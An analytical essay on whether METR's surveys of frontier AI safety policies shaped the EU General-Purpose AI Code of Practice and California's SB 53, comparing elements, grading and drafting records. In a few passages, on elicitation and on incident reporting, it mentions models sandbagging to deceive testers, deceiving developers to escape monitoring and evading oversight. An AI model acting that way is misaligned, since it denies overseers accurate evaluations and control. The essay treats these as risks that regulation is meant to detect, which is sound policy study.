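| NVIDIA | 3 | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 3 | 8% | Not graded |

METR's count and SaferAI's score rank the companies in similar orders, with a rank correlation of about 0.84. The seven companies with eight or nine elements are also SaferAI's top seven. But the count is nearly useless for ranking companies within that group, because the five policies with all nine elements score anywhere from 18 to 34 percent. Outside that group, Magic, with seven elements, scores lower than NVIDIA, with three.

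Google DeepMind's capability thresholds are an example of an element that is present but scored badly. METR counts the element as present, correctly by its own definition. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 25 percent for the quality of its thresholds stated in words, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got 50 percent. They objected that Google DeepMind mostly has a single level for each threat, whereas the other three have tiers that trigger different responses. They also gave it 10 percent for its description of the risk it will tolerate, because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term.

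The criticism of the undefined terms is the stronger of the two. Google DeepMind does have two levels for AI research, and a single well-placed threshold could protect people better than two vague ones. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 75 percent for its security targets, three times its score for thresholds. Google DeepMind gets credit for both in METR's table, so a reader could not see that difference there.

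Likewise, METR credits nine policies with a testing schedule, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 10 percent or less for the frequency of their tests. At least four of the nine policies must therefore belong to those seven companies. METR can accept a promise to test before deployment, whereas SaferAI also wants tests at a fixed interval or after a stated increase in computing power.

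The graders' judgements also need checking. On commitments to halt development, Stelling and colleagues gave 50 percent to Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, and 25 percent or less to every other company. xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down in some circumstances, while Microsoft and G42 promised to pause. Under SaferAI's own rule that firm language earns more than discretionary language, both companies should have scored higher than xAI.

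Small gaps in the totals also mean little. Meta's total is one point higher than Google DeepMind's, but the Institute graded Google DeepMind higher, although it was grading newer texts.

### Presence and quality

These results support the criticism that a table of shared elements, like METR's, makes weak policies look like strong ones and makes existing company practice the standard. None of the graders directs this criticism at METR by name.

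The first half of the criticism is fair, at least for the table. Microsoft and Anthropic have identical rows, but SaferAI scored one company almost twice as high as the other.

A survey of common elements cannot include anything that every company leaves out. No company promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, so that promise could not appear on METR's list, however valuable it might be. A company that combined the best existing provisions from all the policies would score only 54 percent on the standard that Stelling and colleagues borrowed from elsewhere, which gives a rough idea of how much the policies all leave out.

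However, only five of the twelve policies had all nine of METR's elements in March 2025, so a rule requiring them would have forced the other seven companies to add something. Companies would also find it hard to call such a rule impractical, because some of their competitors had already accepted each part of it. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue for comparing companies because one company's commitment to a measure undermines the claim that the measure is premature.

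METR can reply that it never set out to grade the policies. Its first edition "describes key shared elements" of three frameworks, and later editions warn readers about the differences between policies. METR also quotes the relevant passages. A reader who compares Microsoft's promise to pause with NVIDIA's single sentence on the subject can see which is stronger more clearly than from SaferAI's figures for halting.

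This defends METR better than it defends relying on its table. The excerpts run to dozens of pages, and a busy official is more likely to remember that eleven of twelve companies protect their weights. It is easy to mistake the presence of policies, or of elements within them, for agreement on their content. In a later series of reports, the Frontier Model Forum cites the publication of frameworks by twelve developers as proof of "a growing industry consensus on responsible development practices". One of the twelve frameworks is Cohere's, which has three of METR's nine elements.

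Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they too assess whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could score well for defining thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for commissioning outside audits from auditors without the necessary expertise. It could also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. SaferAI's assessment is more informative than METR's because it asks many more questions and gives partial credit, but both organisations grade documents and cannot check what happens inside the companies.

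Schuett and colleagues argue that a legal requirement to have a frontier AI safety policy should stay abstract for now, perhaps with a high-level description of the policy's purpose and key components. The risks are poorly understood, testing practices are not settled, and experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate. The companies have most of the expertise, so a regulator that wrote detailed thresholds would probably get them wrong. On this argument, an early law should contain little more than a short list of elements.

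But they attach the condition that regulators and third parties closely oversee how companies put the principles into practice, because companies' incentives differ from the public's. They also say the rules should become more specific as regulators gain expertise. A law that copied the list without the oversight would have most of the weaknesses the graders found.

### Proposals for stronger policies

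*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposed fixes to the policies themselves. Pistillo wrote it in January 2025 for Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, and cited METR's 2024 survey for the general term "frontier safety policies". He sorted researchers' criticisms into three groups: the policies were too vague, they covered too few risks and levels of risk, and outsiders could not verify them, partly because each company used its own scale.

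His main proposal is to replace each company's thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something highly dangerous. For example, if a model cannot scheme against its developers without first understanding its own situation, testers can look for that understanding and treat it as an early warning. Testing for a series of such skills would give companies several successive warnings and let outsiders compare companies on the same scale. The Frontier Model Forum could seek a first agreement among developers, which standards bodies such as ISO would then develop into a formal standard.

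Under the second proposal, companies would commit to making a safety case at set points in development and deployment. They would choose their safeguards based on the case's conclusions and the level of confidence in those conclusions, and would revise the policy in light of what they learned.

A common scale would do more for comparison than another list of elements, because two companies with a threshold for the same skill would at least be measuring the same thing. But it is hard to show that a skill is necessary for a dangerous capability. If a model can reach that capability by another route, testers who wait for the expected precursor will get no warning. Keeping the scale current would also be difficult. Schuett and colleagues note that voluntary standards can be slow to update, especially when many parties must agree, and Pistillo himself complains that models are already outpacing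 the policies.

Safety cases were easier for companies to adopt on their own, as Google DeepMind did, with an internal body judging them. A regulator that required safety cases would still have to determine how good each one was.

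## Whether drafters of the European code used the surveys

The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Companies that sign it promise to write and follow a "Safety and Security Framework", which is a frontier safety policy. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, which scored the twelve policies. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given a month after the Code's final text came out, Campos (2025) listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and said that Meta had not yet signed.

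Because the Code asks for the kind of document METR had been surveying, it is natural to suppose that its drafters worked from the surveys. If they did, some of the following should be true:

- An edition of the survey came out before the draft it influenced.
- A draft, or the drafters' commentary on it, cites the survey.
- METR took part in the drafting.
- A drafter says that the survey was useful.
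- The text matches the survey at a point where it matches neither the Seoul Commitments nor a company's own policy.

Drafters could have used a survey only if it came out before the Code, but an earlier date is very weak evidence that they did, because much other writing on AI safety also predates the Code. A citation, or a drafter's statement that the surveys were used, would nearly settle the question. METR's participation in the drafting would show that it had a chance to press its views, but its staff could have done that without anyone reading a survey. Distinctive wording shared by a survey and the Code would be good evidence, but it is hard to find because most of each survey consists of quotations from company policies, which a drafter could have copied from the companies' websites instead.

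### Which edition could have informed which draft

Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Code for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. They began in October 2024 and were due to finish by early May 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

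| Date | The Code | METR's surveys |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | AI Act comes into force | First edition: three policies, eight elements |
| October 2024 | Drafting begins | |
| November 2024 | First draft | Second edition: same policies, same elements |
| December 2024 | Second draft | |
| March 2025 | Third draft | Third edition: twelve policies, nine elements, first counts |
| July 2025 | Final text | |
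| December 2025 | | Fourth edition, which quotes the Code |

The August 2024 edition was available throughout the drafting. The November edition may have come out too late for the first draft, but this hardly matters because METR had not changed the list of elements. The March 2025 edition came out in the same month as the third draft, so unless METR shared it early, its counts could have affected only the final text. The December edition came out after the drafting had ended, so it could only record what the drafters had done.

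The outline of the Code was already in place by March. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) includes measures on a Safety and Security Framework, a schedule for assessing risk over a model's life, mitigations, decisions on development and deployment, ownership of risk within the company, and checks on whether the company follows its framework. Most of METR's elements fit under one of these headings. The finding that, say, nine of twelve companies had a testing schedule might have helped the drafters defend a measure against companies that called it unrealistic, but it came too late to have suggested the measure. If a survey shaped the outline, it was one of the 2024 editions, which covered only three companies and contained no counts.

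### What the drafters said about their sources

In their opening statement to the first draft, the chairs named several sources besides the AI Act itself: the literature on AI governance, "international approaches", earlier EU codes such as the one on disinformation, and the expertise of their working groups. The Act requires them to take international approaches into account, and the Seoul Commitments are an obvious example. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs also named "industry best practice" and the experience of the companies. Neither statement mentions METR or its surveys. The surveys could fall under "literature", or could have been a convenient way to learn about industry practice, but both terms could cover almost anything. No drafter is known to have publicly cited or acknowledged the surveys.

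In the first draft, the chairs suggested using "if-then" requirements: if a model "is assessed to have capability X, Y risk mitigations must be in place". This is the nearest thing to a borrowed phrase in the draft, but it comes from outside the survey. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment contains almost exactly the same formula. METR had helped to develop the idea behind the formula, so the phrase is some evidence that METR influenced how the drafters thought, but not that they read the survey, which describes the same commitments in different terms.

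Several of the drafters also knew the subject well enough not to need a survey. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the working group on governance, had co-written both the July 2024 chapter that listed four typical components of these policies and the paper on risk thresholds by Koessler and colleagues. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical mitigation, had publicly welcomed the Seoul Commitments. Two more vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, came from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Campos, Rajkumar co-founded the institute and Zacherl joined it very early. Its staff later compiled their own list of emerging practices. The drafters may still have used METR's survey as a reference, but their experience makes it a less likely source for the basic structure.

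The companies could also tell the drafters about their practices directly. Campos counts more than ten workshops between the drafters and model providers. In a confidential letter now in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of providers thanked the chairs for considering their concerns about the first draft and acknowledged some clarifications in the second. A drafter could ask Microsoft whether it could accept a requirement to pause, without consulting METR's table.

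METR seems to have taken part in the process. Campos said that it "included top leaders in the field such as METR, RAND", but not whether METR attended meetings, sent written comments or advised the chairs. Participation alone was not unusual, since the chairs received 427 submissions to the initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. It is reasonable to conclude from Campos's remark that METR had some access to the drafters, but the remark does not connect that access with the surveys. METR's staff could just as well have used it to discuss how to test models, which is their main work.

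METR does not claim that its surveys influenced the Code in the place one might expect it to, the introduction to the December 2025 edition. There it takes credit for introducing the concept of frontier safety policies in 2023, but presents the Code only as "relevant guidance" to set beside them. In the month after the Code's final text came out, METR published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model framework for companies to adapt. It drew primarily on the Code and only secondarily on METR's own survey, so in that case the Code clearly influenced METR.

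### METR's contract with the AI Office

METR also has a paid relationship with the AI Office, which might look like a more direct channel. METR says on its website that a small part of its income comes from a technical assistance contract to support the Office's methods for assessing loss-of-control risks. It gives no start date there, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* mentions the arrangement in summer 2026, so it existed by then.

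The contract's subject matches one part of a tender that the Commission opened while the drafters were finishing the Code. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025), dated 2 May, puts the tender's value at 9 million euros. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), divides the work into six lots, including one on loss of control. For that lot, a contractor would run workshops with the AI Office to model how the risk could arise, propose thresholds and develop private tests for the Commission. The notice states that the purpose is to help the Office monitor compliance and does not mention help with writing the Code.

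If METR's contract came from this tender, it almost certainly began after drafting ended. The tender opened about ten weeks before the final text appeared, and SecureBio (2026) announced on 3 February 2026 that its consortium had won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Office might have awarded the loss-of-control lot earlier. But METR does not say that its contract came from this tender, so an earlier arrangement remains possible.

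Another contractor, Technopolis Group, which later won work on sociotechnical risks, says it helped the AI Office prepare the first Code. METR describes its work only as help with methods for assessing risk. That work could matter a good deal for how strictly the Office applies the Code, because someone has to decide what counts as adequate evidence that a model is under control. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But influence on enforcement in 2026 would not show that METR's surveys influenced the text of 2025.

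### Comparing the text with METR's elements

In the December 2025 edition of its survey, METR pairs passages from the final Code with the common elements it identified. The table uses those pairings and adds, for each, the closest source other than the surveys.

| METR's element | Provision of the Code | What it requires | Closest other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Measure 4.1 | Measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including one the model has not reached | Tiers in company policies |
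| Model weight security | Commitment 6 | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | The AI Act |
| Deployment mitigations | Measure 5.1 | Safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks | Seoul Commitments, company policies |
| Halting deployment and development | Measure 4.2 | Going ahead only if the risks are acceptable | Seoul Commitments |
| Capability elicitation | Appendix 3.2 | State-of-the-art efforts to bring out what a model can do | Company policies |
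| Evaluation frequency | Measures 1.2 and 7.6 | Lighter tests at set points, a full assessment before release, and later updates | Seoul Commitments, company policies |
| Accountability | Measure 8.1 | Clear responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking risk | Seoul Commitments, corporate risk management |

Every element in the table has a counterpart in the Code, as one would expect if the drafters had used METR's list as a checklist. But every counterpart also has another plausible source, and in two cases the wording suggests that METR was not the source.

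Security is the clearer of the two cases. Article 55 of the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for these models and their physical infrastructure. Commitment 6 repeats the phrase and also covers the infrastructure, whereas METR's element concerns only unauthorised access to the weights. The Act came into force four weeks before METR published its first edition, so the drafters took this commitment from the law they were implementing.

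The Act also accounts for the Code's choice of risks better than METR's survey does. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It treats models that create or improve other models as one way of losing control. If the drafters had worked from the three threat models METR found most common, they would probably have given automated AI research its own category and left out manipulation, which METR found in only some policies.

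Recital 110 of the Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, is a much closer match. It lists lower "barriers to entry" for weapons of this kind, and cyber capabilities such as vulnerability discovery and "operational use". The Code uses both quoted phrases. The recital also mentions disinformation and models that copy themselves or train other models. The drafters reorganised this material but did not need METR to supply it.

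On thresholds, the Code is closer than the Seoul text to METR's element. The Seoul Commitments let companies define thresholds in several ways, while Measure 4.1 requires them to be based on capabilities, with risk estimates as an optional addition, which rules out a threshold like xAI's limit on answered questions. The measure fits METR's definition well, but it fits equally well with the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and with Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's advice to make day-to-day decisions mainly by capability. Even the more unusual requirement to include a tier that the model has not yet reached resembles G42's promise to define a more advanced threshold whenever a model reaches an existing one. Campos says that SaferAI co-wrote G42's framework, so people who followed the drafting could also have learned of the idea that way.

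The halting rule is less informative. A signatory proceeds with developing or releasing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, a rule close to the fourth Seoul commitment. The Code covers development and deployment in a single measure, as the Seoul text does, whereas METR has counted them separately since March 2025.

The Code's testing schedule has more in common with particular companies' policies. Signatories run lighter tests at points they define by, for example, time or training compute. They also update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Seoul Commitments contain no interval, but Anthropic and Microsoft both used six months. METR asks for concrete timelines in its definition but doesn't recommend one, so if the drafters found the six-month figure in a survey, it was in a quotation from a company.

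### Elicitation

The best case for METR's influence is elicitation, which the Seoul Commitments and the other early lists omit. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities, and to reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by performing badly on purpose. The techniques it suggests include giving the model more computing power while it answers, better scaffolds, more tools, and fine-tuning. METR names most of these in its explanation of elicitation. A drafter with only the Seoul text would have had to find the idea elsewhere, and METR's first edition gave it its own heading more than two months before the Code's first draft.

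However, company policies explain the details at least as well. Under the Code, testers should match the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage, and the tools and scaffolds the model will have in its expected use. Anthropic and Microsoft already applied the first standard, and Google DeepMind aimed to meet the second. METR's own definition is more general and contains neither.

Professional testers would also have raised the subject. Campos says Matthias Samwald, who chaired the working group on risk assessment, had done good work on evaluations, and both METR and the UK institute's former staff knew the problem first-hand. The Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and it would be hard to write a serious rule on that without addressing weak tests. The match is therefore consistent with METR's influence, through the survey or in conversation, but it doesn't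 show whether the drafters drew on the survey or on the policies it quotes.

Lily Stelling, the lead author of SaferAI's scores, had earlier led a study called *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, published in April 2025. She and her co-authors searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety policies and model cards, for passages relevant to the sixteen safety and security commitments in the code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies. They warned that the results did not indicate legal compliance, and they took no position on whether the measures or the policies were good.

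The study shows that most of the draft had some precedent in the industry. That is weaker than showing that companies agreed with the draft, because a relevant quotation can be much weaker than the measure it accompanies. It also doesn't show where the drafters found an idea. If at least five companies had published something on a subject, a drafter could have learned about it from any of them, from a workshop, or from METR.

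### Where the Code goes beyond the policies

The Code's most demanding requirements cannot have come from a survey of common elements, because few or no companies were meeting them. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, points out in his AI Frontiers commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that no company's framework fully covered all four of the Code's compulsory risks. For example, Anthropic's left out manipulation and Meta's left out loss of control.

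The largest change is in how companies analyse risk. Under a typical policy, a company compares a test result with a capability threshold. The Code also requires signatories to work out how the model could cause harm, then estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be, in words, numbers or rough ranges. Campos gives the example of a company that estimates a chance of between 1 and 10 percent that someone will misuse its model to kill more than a thousand people, given its planned safeguards. Although such an estimate could easily be wrong, a regulator would learn from it how much risk the company thinks it is taking, which none of the twelve policies reveals. Campos expects companies to leave these figures out of the summaries they publish, so governments would learn more than the public.

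Campos traces this approach to risk management in other high-risk industries, and considers the Code a large improvement on SaferAI's proposal for adapting the approach to frontier AI. His organisation has an interest in this account, but the structure of the Code supports it. Signatories identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, signatories add safeguards and repeat the cycle. METR's nine elements fit into this cycle, but its list does not set out the cycle itself.

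The Code is also stricter on security than several of the policies. Signatories must specify which attackers their defences are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Campos reads this as roughly RAND's level 3, one level above what Google DeepMind recommended for a model that gives dangerous help with biological weapons. METR's March edition summarised RAND's levels, but Campos names RAND as a participant in the process, so the drafters had a more direct source.

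Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model. Outside evaluation was optional in the Seoul text and conditional in OpenAI's Version 2. A signatory must also report serious incidents to the authorities, and the first report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on severity. This requirement comes from the AI Act.

In one respect, the Code covers less than some of the policies. Papadatos notes that it applies to models on the EU market, so it doesn't cover a model that a company trains and uses only for its own AI research, even if that is the company's most capable model. The company's own policy could still apply to that model.

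## Whether drafters of American state laws used the surveys

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to write safety protocols. METR didn't publish its first comparison of developers' policies until 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. The central duty of the later state laws, to write a safety policy and follow it, therefore can't have come from the surveys. It may have come partly from the 2023 proposal by METR's founders, but that proposal cited a California senator's press release about responsible scaling, so the idea had already reached the state's legislature.

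SB 1047 was much stricter than the law California eventually passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill for a July hearing, summarises what SB 1047 would have done. The earlier bill covered models that cost over $100 million and took 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Before training one, a developer needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill also required outside auditors and created a state board to oversee developers. The fine for a model that caused serious harm could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

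Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how they were used, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He did not object to the protocols, and wrote in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted," so Wiener had good reason to propose them again.

### The sources that sponsors and legislators named

After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, which had published Karnofsky's primer on if-then commitments. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out on 17 June 2025. It recommended more transparency about how companies manage risk, a system for reporting incidents, whistleblower protection and third-party assessments.

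Wiener's new bill, SB 53, did not at first cover safety policies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from April, describes a bill that would create a public computing cluster called CalCompute and protect whistleblowers. The Senate passed the bill in that form in May, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. By 8 July, Wiener had added a duty to publish a "safety and security protocol", the name SB 1047 had used. METR's March 2025 edition, the first with counts, had then been public for about four months. The counts were therefore available before he added the duty, whereas in Europe they came too late to affect the outline of the Code.

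Several people involved in the bill named their sources:

- The Assembly privacy committee wrote that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". It was discussing how the bill decides which developers to cover.
- The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said in a press release that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning promises by developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.
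- Secure AI Project, one of three groups that sponsored the bill, wrote a letter that appears in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The letter calls the California Report the foundation for the bill and traces the required contents of a protocol to three sources: the report, companies' voluntary commitments and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose.
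- Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other companies already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Its letter is in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September.

The Secure AI Project letter is the most useful of these because it comes from a sponsor and explains where particular provisions came from. But it describes the bill as it stood before the September amendments, and the sponsor, who was trying to win votes, had reason to stress the governor's own report.

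Neither of the two September analyses names METR, even in its list of supporters. FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, lists at least a dozen staff analyses of SB 53, so others may name it. The bill's opponents also argued from the California Report, which both sides expected legislators to respect. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted it to argue against the bill's reporting duties and its focus on large companies.

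### How capability thresholds got into the bill

The California Report is therefore the most likely route by which METR's surveys could have influenced SB 53. Both the report and METR's March edition quote OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. METR's edition quotes it in connection with OpenAI's deep research model. But the working group took at least this quotation directly from OpenAI's document on two later models, o3 and o4-mini, which came out in April 2025, after METR's edition.

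That quotation then helped change the bill. The July version of SB 53 required developers to describe their tests, safeguards, cybersecurity and use of third parties, but did not mention capability thresholds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought these descriptions might not reveal enough about what the models could do. It quoted OpenAI's warning from the California Report, along with Google's statement, also in the report, that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Wiener agreed to add thresholds to what developers had to describe.

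This is hard to explain if the drafter was working from METR's list. Capability thresholds are the first element on it, and nine of the twelve policies had them in March. A duty to disclose thresholds would also have suited a bill about transparency, so there was no obvious political reason to leave it out. The committee's justification was that thresholds are "ubiquitous throughout the foundation model ecosystem" and that outside experts could use them to check companies' claims. METR's table would have been the natural evidence that thresholds are widespread, even though it shows three companies without them, but the committee relied on the two companies' documents instead.

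The committee also took a revenue threshold directly from Anthropic. It limited the bill to developers with annual revenue above $100 million, and noted that Anthropic had used this figure in a proposal published on 7 July. The legislature later raised the threshold to $500 million.

### The enacted list and METR's elements

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Section 22757.12(a) of the law, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's "frontier AI framework" must cover. The table matches them with METR's nine elements.

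| METR's element | Closest item in SB 53's list | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | (2) Defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Where the thresholds lie |
| Model weight security | (7) Cybersecurity for unreleased weights | Which attackers to defend against |
| Deployment mitigations | (3) Applying mitigations based on the assessments | Which mitigations, and how strong |
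| Halting deployment | (4) Reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company | Whether weak mitigations prevent release |
| Halting development | None | Everything |
| Capability elicitation | None | Everything |
| Evaluation frequency | (6), in part: deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures | When else to test |
| Accountability | (5) Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations; (9) internal governance | Who is responsible, and which outsiders to use |
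| Updating the policy | (6) Revisiting and updating the framework | What prompts a change |

Seven of the nine elements at least partly match an item in the law, and seven of the law's ten items match an element. Some of the matches are loose. For example, METR defines accountability as oversight that encourages a company to follow its policy, but item 5 concerns outsiders who assess a model's risks. An outside evaluator could satisfy item 5 without checking whether the company had followed its policy.

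In its December 2025 edition, METR quotes SB 53 beside its entries on thresholds, weight security, mitigations, deployment decisions, timing and accountability, but not beside those on halting development or elicitation. The quotations show that the law resembles METR's list, but METR added them after the law had passed, so they are not evidence of how it was drafted.

The elements that SB 53 omits are more informative about its drafters' sources. One is elicitation, which was the best evidence that METR might have influenced the European Code. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses its thresholds, but has no provision on whether the tests should bring out the most a model can do. SB 53 also has no rule on halting development, but this is weaker evidence. Both the Seoul Commitments and METR's list include such a rule, and a legislature that had chosen disclosure over the bans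 in SB 1047 would probably have dropped it whichever source the drafters used.

The law's choice of risks also differs from METR's. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. This list includes loss of control but not automated AI research, whereas METR's three most common threat models include automated AI research instead. The California Report names hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and the legislature repeated those three in the law's findings.

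The September amendments brought the text closer to METR's list. The July version did not include items 4 (decisions to deploy) and 9 (internal governance) among the contents of a protocol, and its counterpart to item 6 was narrower. A drafter could have found these elements in METR's March edition, the company policies, paragraphs IV and VI of the Seoul Commitments, or the European Code, which the Commission had published in July. The amendments also replaced the term "safety and security protocol" with "frontier AI framework", which is closer to the titles of several company policies.

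### What it means to describe an approach

SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework "how the large frontier developer approaches" each of the ten subjects, but does not specify what that approach should be. The July version had called for a description "in specific detail", and the trade groups thanked Wiener for changing the level of detail required. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

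Suppose two companies publish frameworks. The first sets its biological threshold at a model that can significantly help a science graduate, and promises not to release a model above it until outside testers have failed to break the safeguards. The second sets its threshold at a model that can design and produce a new pathogen with no human help, and lets its chief executive decide on release. Both have described their approach to thresholds, mitigations and deployment, and the law gives the state no ground to prefer the first.

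However, the law requires each company to comply with whatever it has published, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If the first company releases a model before the outside tests, it breaks the law, while the second could release the same model legally. Making voluntary promises binding in this way also gives companies a reason to promise less. A court could find that Microsoft had broken its commitment to pause when it can't mitigate a risk, but it would be much harder to show that NVIDIA had broken its vaguer promise on pausing.

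The $1 million penalty is small for the companies concerned. It is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the minimum revenue for the full set of duties. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. It could therefore relax a rule and release a model under the new one before publishing the change. Anthropic's revision clause is stricter because it requires publication before a change takes effect.

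The state will also find it hard to discover violations. The July amendments would have required annual third-party audits, from 2030, of whether each large developer followed its own protocol. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) still described the bill's "auditing requirements" on 20 August, but the September amendments removed them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Schuett and colleagues warned about this weakness when they recommended abstract rules only alongside close oversight.

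SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither prohibition applies to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer that released a covered model today without this summary, as xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, would be breaking the law.

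### Duties the surveys do not contain

Three of the ten subjects have no equivalent among METR's elements. Item 1 covers how a developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Item 8 covers critical safety incidents, and item 10 covers catastrophic risks from models that the developer uses internally, including models that get around the developer's oversight.

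Other sections of the law turn the last two into separate duties. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The legislature narrowed some of the other kinds of incident before passing the bill. Any theft of a model's weights counted under the July text, but under the final text a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

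Both duties have a clear source in the California Report, which proposed mandatory incident reports from developers alongside voluntary ones from users, and warned that capable models might deceive their overseers during internal use. METR may have contributed to the second idea through its other work. In January 2025 it published a post arguing that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and Americans for Responsible Innovation links to that post in its critique. But the critique came out after the law passed, so the link shows only that campaigners were reading METR by then.

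SB 53's whistleblower rules partly overlap with the surveys. METR quotes four companies that describe reporting channels or protections for staff, but the companies can withdraw these promises. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for safety who disclose a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The final version does not protect contractors, so it excludes many outside testers.

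### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required large developers to have a written safety protocol and to report serious incidents. It gave them 72 hours to report and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The California committee that compared the two bills found that they defined the risks similarly. In July it listed third-party audits as perhaps the largest difference, but its September comparison no longer mentions audits in the New York act.

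Drafters in California and New York evidently read each other's bills. The California committee cited New York's 72-hour deadline when it explained why SB 53 needed faster reporting of emergencies. The RAISE Act was still awaiting a decision by New York's governor on 11 September 2025, the day before California's Assembly approved SB 53, so anyone amending the act after that could work from the finished Californian text. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Its safety protocol matches the subject of METR's surveys, but SB 1047 had already supplied the model for it, and the surveys contain no counterpart to the act's reporting deadline or fines.

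Newsom encouraged this kind of borrowing. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that he described the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement.

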